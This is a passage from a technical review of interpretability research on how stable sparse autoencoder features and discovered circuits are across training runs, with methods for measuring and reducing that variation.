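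Patil and colleagues also defend unstable features, arguing that the features' effects are stable even though each seed gives a different dictionary. When they removed a feature that tracked a physical quantity, the network's output changed mainly in a limited region of space and time. They report that the size of this region varied little between networks trained from different seeds.

The paper's evidence doesn't support its conclusion well. The procedure takes its features from the first of the three SAEs for each network, so it doesn't test whether the effects survive a change of SAE seed. The text gives a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but the results table it refers to lists values from 0.11 to 0.33. Under the paper's definition, the table also shows that removing randomly chosen features with similar activity had a more localised effect for four of the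 six equations, although the text presents these numbers as a success.

### Doubts about how serious the instability is

Other researchers argue that SAE features are more stable than commonly thought. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) assumes that a language model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features. It proves that, under certain conditions, a small dictionary recovers the most common of these features, and a larger one recovers those and some rarer ones.

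They tested this on two large embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five larger sizes. They also trained SAEs on five different collections of text. The SAEs for any two collections shared between 26% and 59% of their features, while the overlap between PCA directions was mostly zero and never more than 15%.

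These results weaken the case that SAE features are arbitrary, but they also show why each feature needs a score, since a researcher with a 4,096-feature SAE still needs to know which 30% don't persist. The design is also a useful example for measuring confidence, because it varies the dictionary's size and the data, whereas the 96 GPT-2 runs varied only the initial weights. Counting the dictionary sizes and text collections in which a feature appears would cover two sources of uncertainty that changing only the seed misses. The count would not estimate one fixed probability, because the difficulty of finding a match changes as the dictionary grows.

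### Resampling in circuit discovery

The practical obstacles are smaller in another branch of interpretability, the search for circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for a particular behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. Researchers look for circuits by measuring the importance of each connection, or edge, between the network's components. Méloux and colleagues treat the result of this search as a statistical estimate and use the bootstrap to measure how much it varies.

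The importance of an edge e comes from an intervention on a pair of inputs. One is an ordinary sentence x, and the other is an altered version x′, for example with a plural subject instead of a singular one:

S(e) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Here M_e(x) is the value that passes along the edge when the network processes x, and Y is a measure of the network's output. The first term is Y for x when the researcher replaces the value on that one edge with the value from x′, and the second is Y without the replacement. The researcher averages S over many pairs to estimate the edge's importance, then uses a selection rule to keep the most important edges as the circuit.

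Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the input pairs and reran the whole procedure on each. They compared the resulting circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that occur in either. Two circuits of 100 edges with 80 in common have an index of 80/120, or 0.67. In separate experiments, they varied the wording of the prompts, the type of intervention and the way of averaging.

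The researchers worked with GPT-2 and two versions of a Llama model with about a billion parameters, on three standard tasks. The circuits were unstable under nearly every kind of change, partly because an edge's importance score varies widely between inputs, even when calculated exactly. Faster approximations add error, and the selection rule can turn small differences in the scores into large differences between circuits. The researchers recommend routinely using the bootstrap and reporting how stable circuits are.

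Some of the proposed obstacles also apply to circuits. Nobody knows the true circuit either, and researchers usually evaluate one circuit at a time, for example by measuring how faithfully it reproduces the network's behaviour. These obstacles therefore can't fully explain why SAE researchers haven't used resampling.

Two differences seem more important. An edge between two given components is the same edge in every rerun, so edges don't have to be matched across reruns. Rerunning the search also takes little compute, because fast methods estimate the importance of all edges from gradients without training anything. An exact calculation needs two runs of the network for every edge and every input, and for that experiment Méloux and colleagues used only GPT-2 and one task. This comparison rests mainly on one study, which reports that uncertainty estimates remain rare for circuits too.

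The Jaccard index describes whole circuits, but because the list of edges is fixed, the same 100 reruns could also be used to report how often each edge was selected. If the reruns used random half-samples of the input pairs instead of bootstrap samples, these proportions would come with the error bounds of stability selection, which SAE features from separate training runs lack.

### Making the features more stable

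Much recent work tries to reduce the variation between SAEs instead of measuring it for each feature. Three approaches do this by changing different parts of training.

Nelson and colleagues change the architecture. Their identifiable SAE keeps the k codes with the largest absolute values, so a code can be negative and one feature can replace two that point in opposite directions. They use a more expressive encoder and encourage the dictionary to satisfy

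(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

This condition, called restricted isometry, means that a code and its reconstruction have nearly the same length. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.9, δ must be at least 0.9, so a small δ rules out near-duplicates. Checking every combination of features is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations that arise from pairs of codes in the data.

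The condition limits how much two codes for the same activation can differ. If both reconstruct it with an error of at most e, their reconstructions are at most 2e apart, and the codes are at most 2e/√(1 − δ) apart. With δ = 0.5, this limit is 0.28 times the activation's length if the SAE misses 1% of the activation's squared length. If the SAE misses 11%, the limit rises to 0.94 times the length, which rules out very little. This kind of stability guarantee therefore depends heavily on good reconstruction. The identifiable SAE has a lower reconstruction error than an ordinary TopK SAE and was more stable in the paper's experiments.

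A simpler approach penalizes the squared size of the SAE's weights. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, this raised the share of live features that recur under Paulo and Belrose's strict definition from less than 2% to about 35%, over three seeds on Pythia 70M. It also roughly doubled the average similarity to the closest feature in another run, to about 0.7.

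Most features died in the process, and at k = 40 only 1,699 of 16,384 remained alive. The number of recurring features rose from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than in percentage terms. The researchers suspect that the penalty works largely by finding a suitable dictionary size, but they didn't train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison. The starting point was also unusually low, given that Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs for a larger Pythia model shared 42% of their features.

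The penalty also seemed to make steering more effective, with the success rate rising from 6.3% to 13.0%. However, the 13.0% leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid explanation. Counting those as failures would reduce it to 8.0%.

Choi and colleagues remove the encoder. For each activation, their method searches for the best sparse code under the current dictionary, as classical sparse coding does. It then recalculates the sizes of the active codes without the L1 penalty, because the penalty makes them too small, and updates the dictionary. An extra term discourages similar features from being active together.

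Across two image models and two language models, the features of different runs had an average similarity of 0.84, and the activations of matched features had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 17.6% and 35.9% higher than the averages of six SAE methods, but only 1.9% and 13.3% higher than the best competitor on each measure. The method therefore mainly improves agreement about when features are active. Searching for every code slows training, and Choi and colleagues haven't tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

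### Why a more stable method still needs an error measure

Even the most stable of these methods leaves many features in doubt. For CLIP, Choi and colleagues trained dictionaries of 12,288 features, of which about 9,000 had an average similarity above 0.7 to their matches in the other two runs, compared with about 4,000 for an ordinary ReLU SAE. Their score for single features identifies the roughly one quarter that fall below this threshold, which the dictionary's average can't do. But each score uses only two other runs, too few to establish that a feature usually reappears.

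High agreement between runs can also result from a fault. When Choi and colleagues left out both the recalculation of code sizes and the term that discourages similar features, the similarity between CLIP dictionaries from different runs rose from 0.78 to 0.84. But 9,270 of the 12,288 features were duplicates, which made good matches easy to find. A method can reduce its variance by adding bias, and agreement between runs measures only the variance.

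These comparisons also used the same training data for every seed, so even perfect agreement would leave the uncertainty from finite data unmeasured.

More stable training does reduce the computation needed to measure error. In the invented dictionary used earlier, two matches out of two gave a 74% chance that a feature belonged to the most stable half. Suppose a better method raised this group's share to 90%, with its reappearance probability still 0.98 and that of the remaining features 0.3. Two matches out of two would then give a 99% chance that a feature belonged to the stable group. But a researcher would first need many runs of the new method, at least once, to learn that 90% of its features are that stable.
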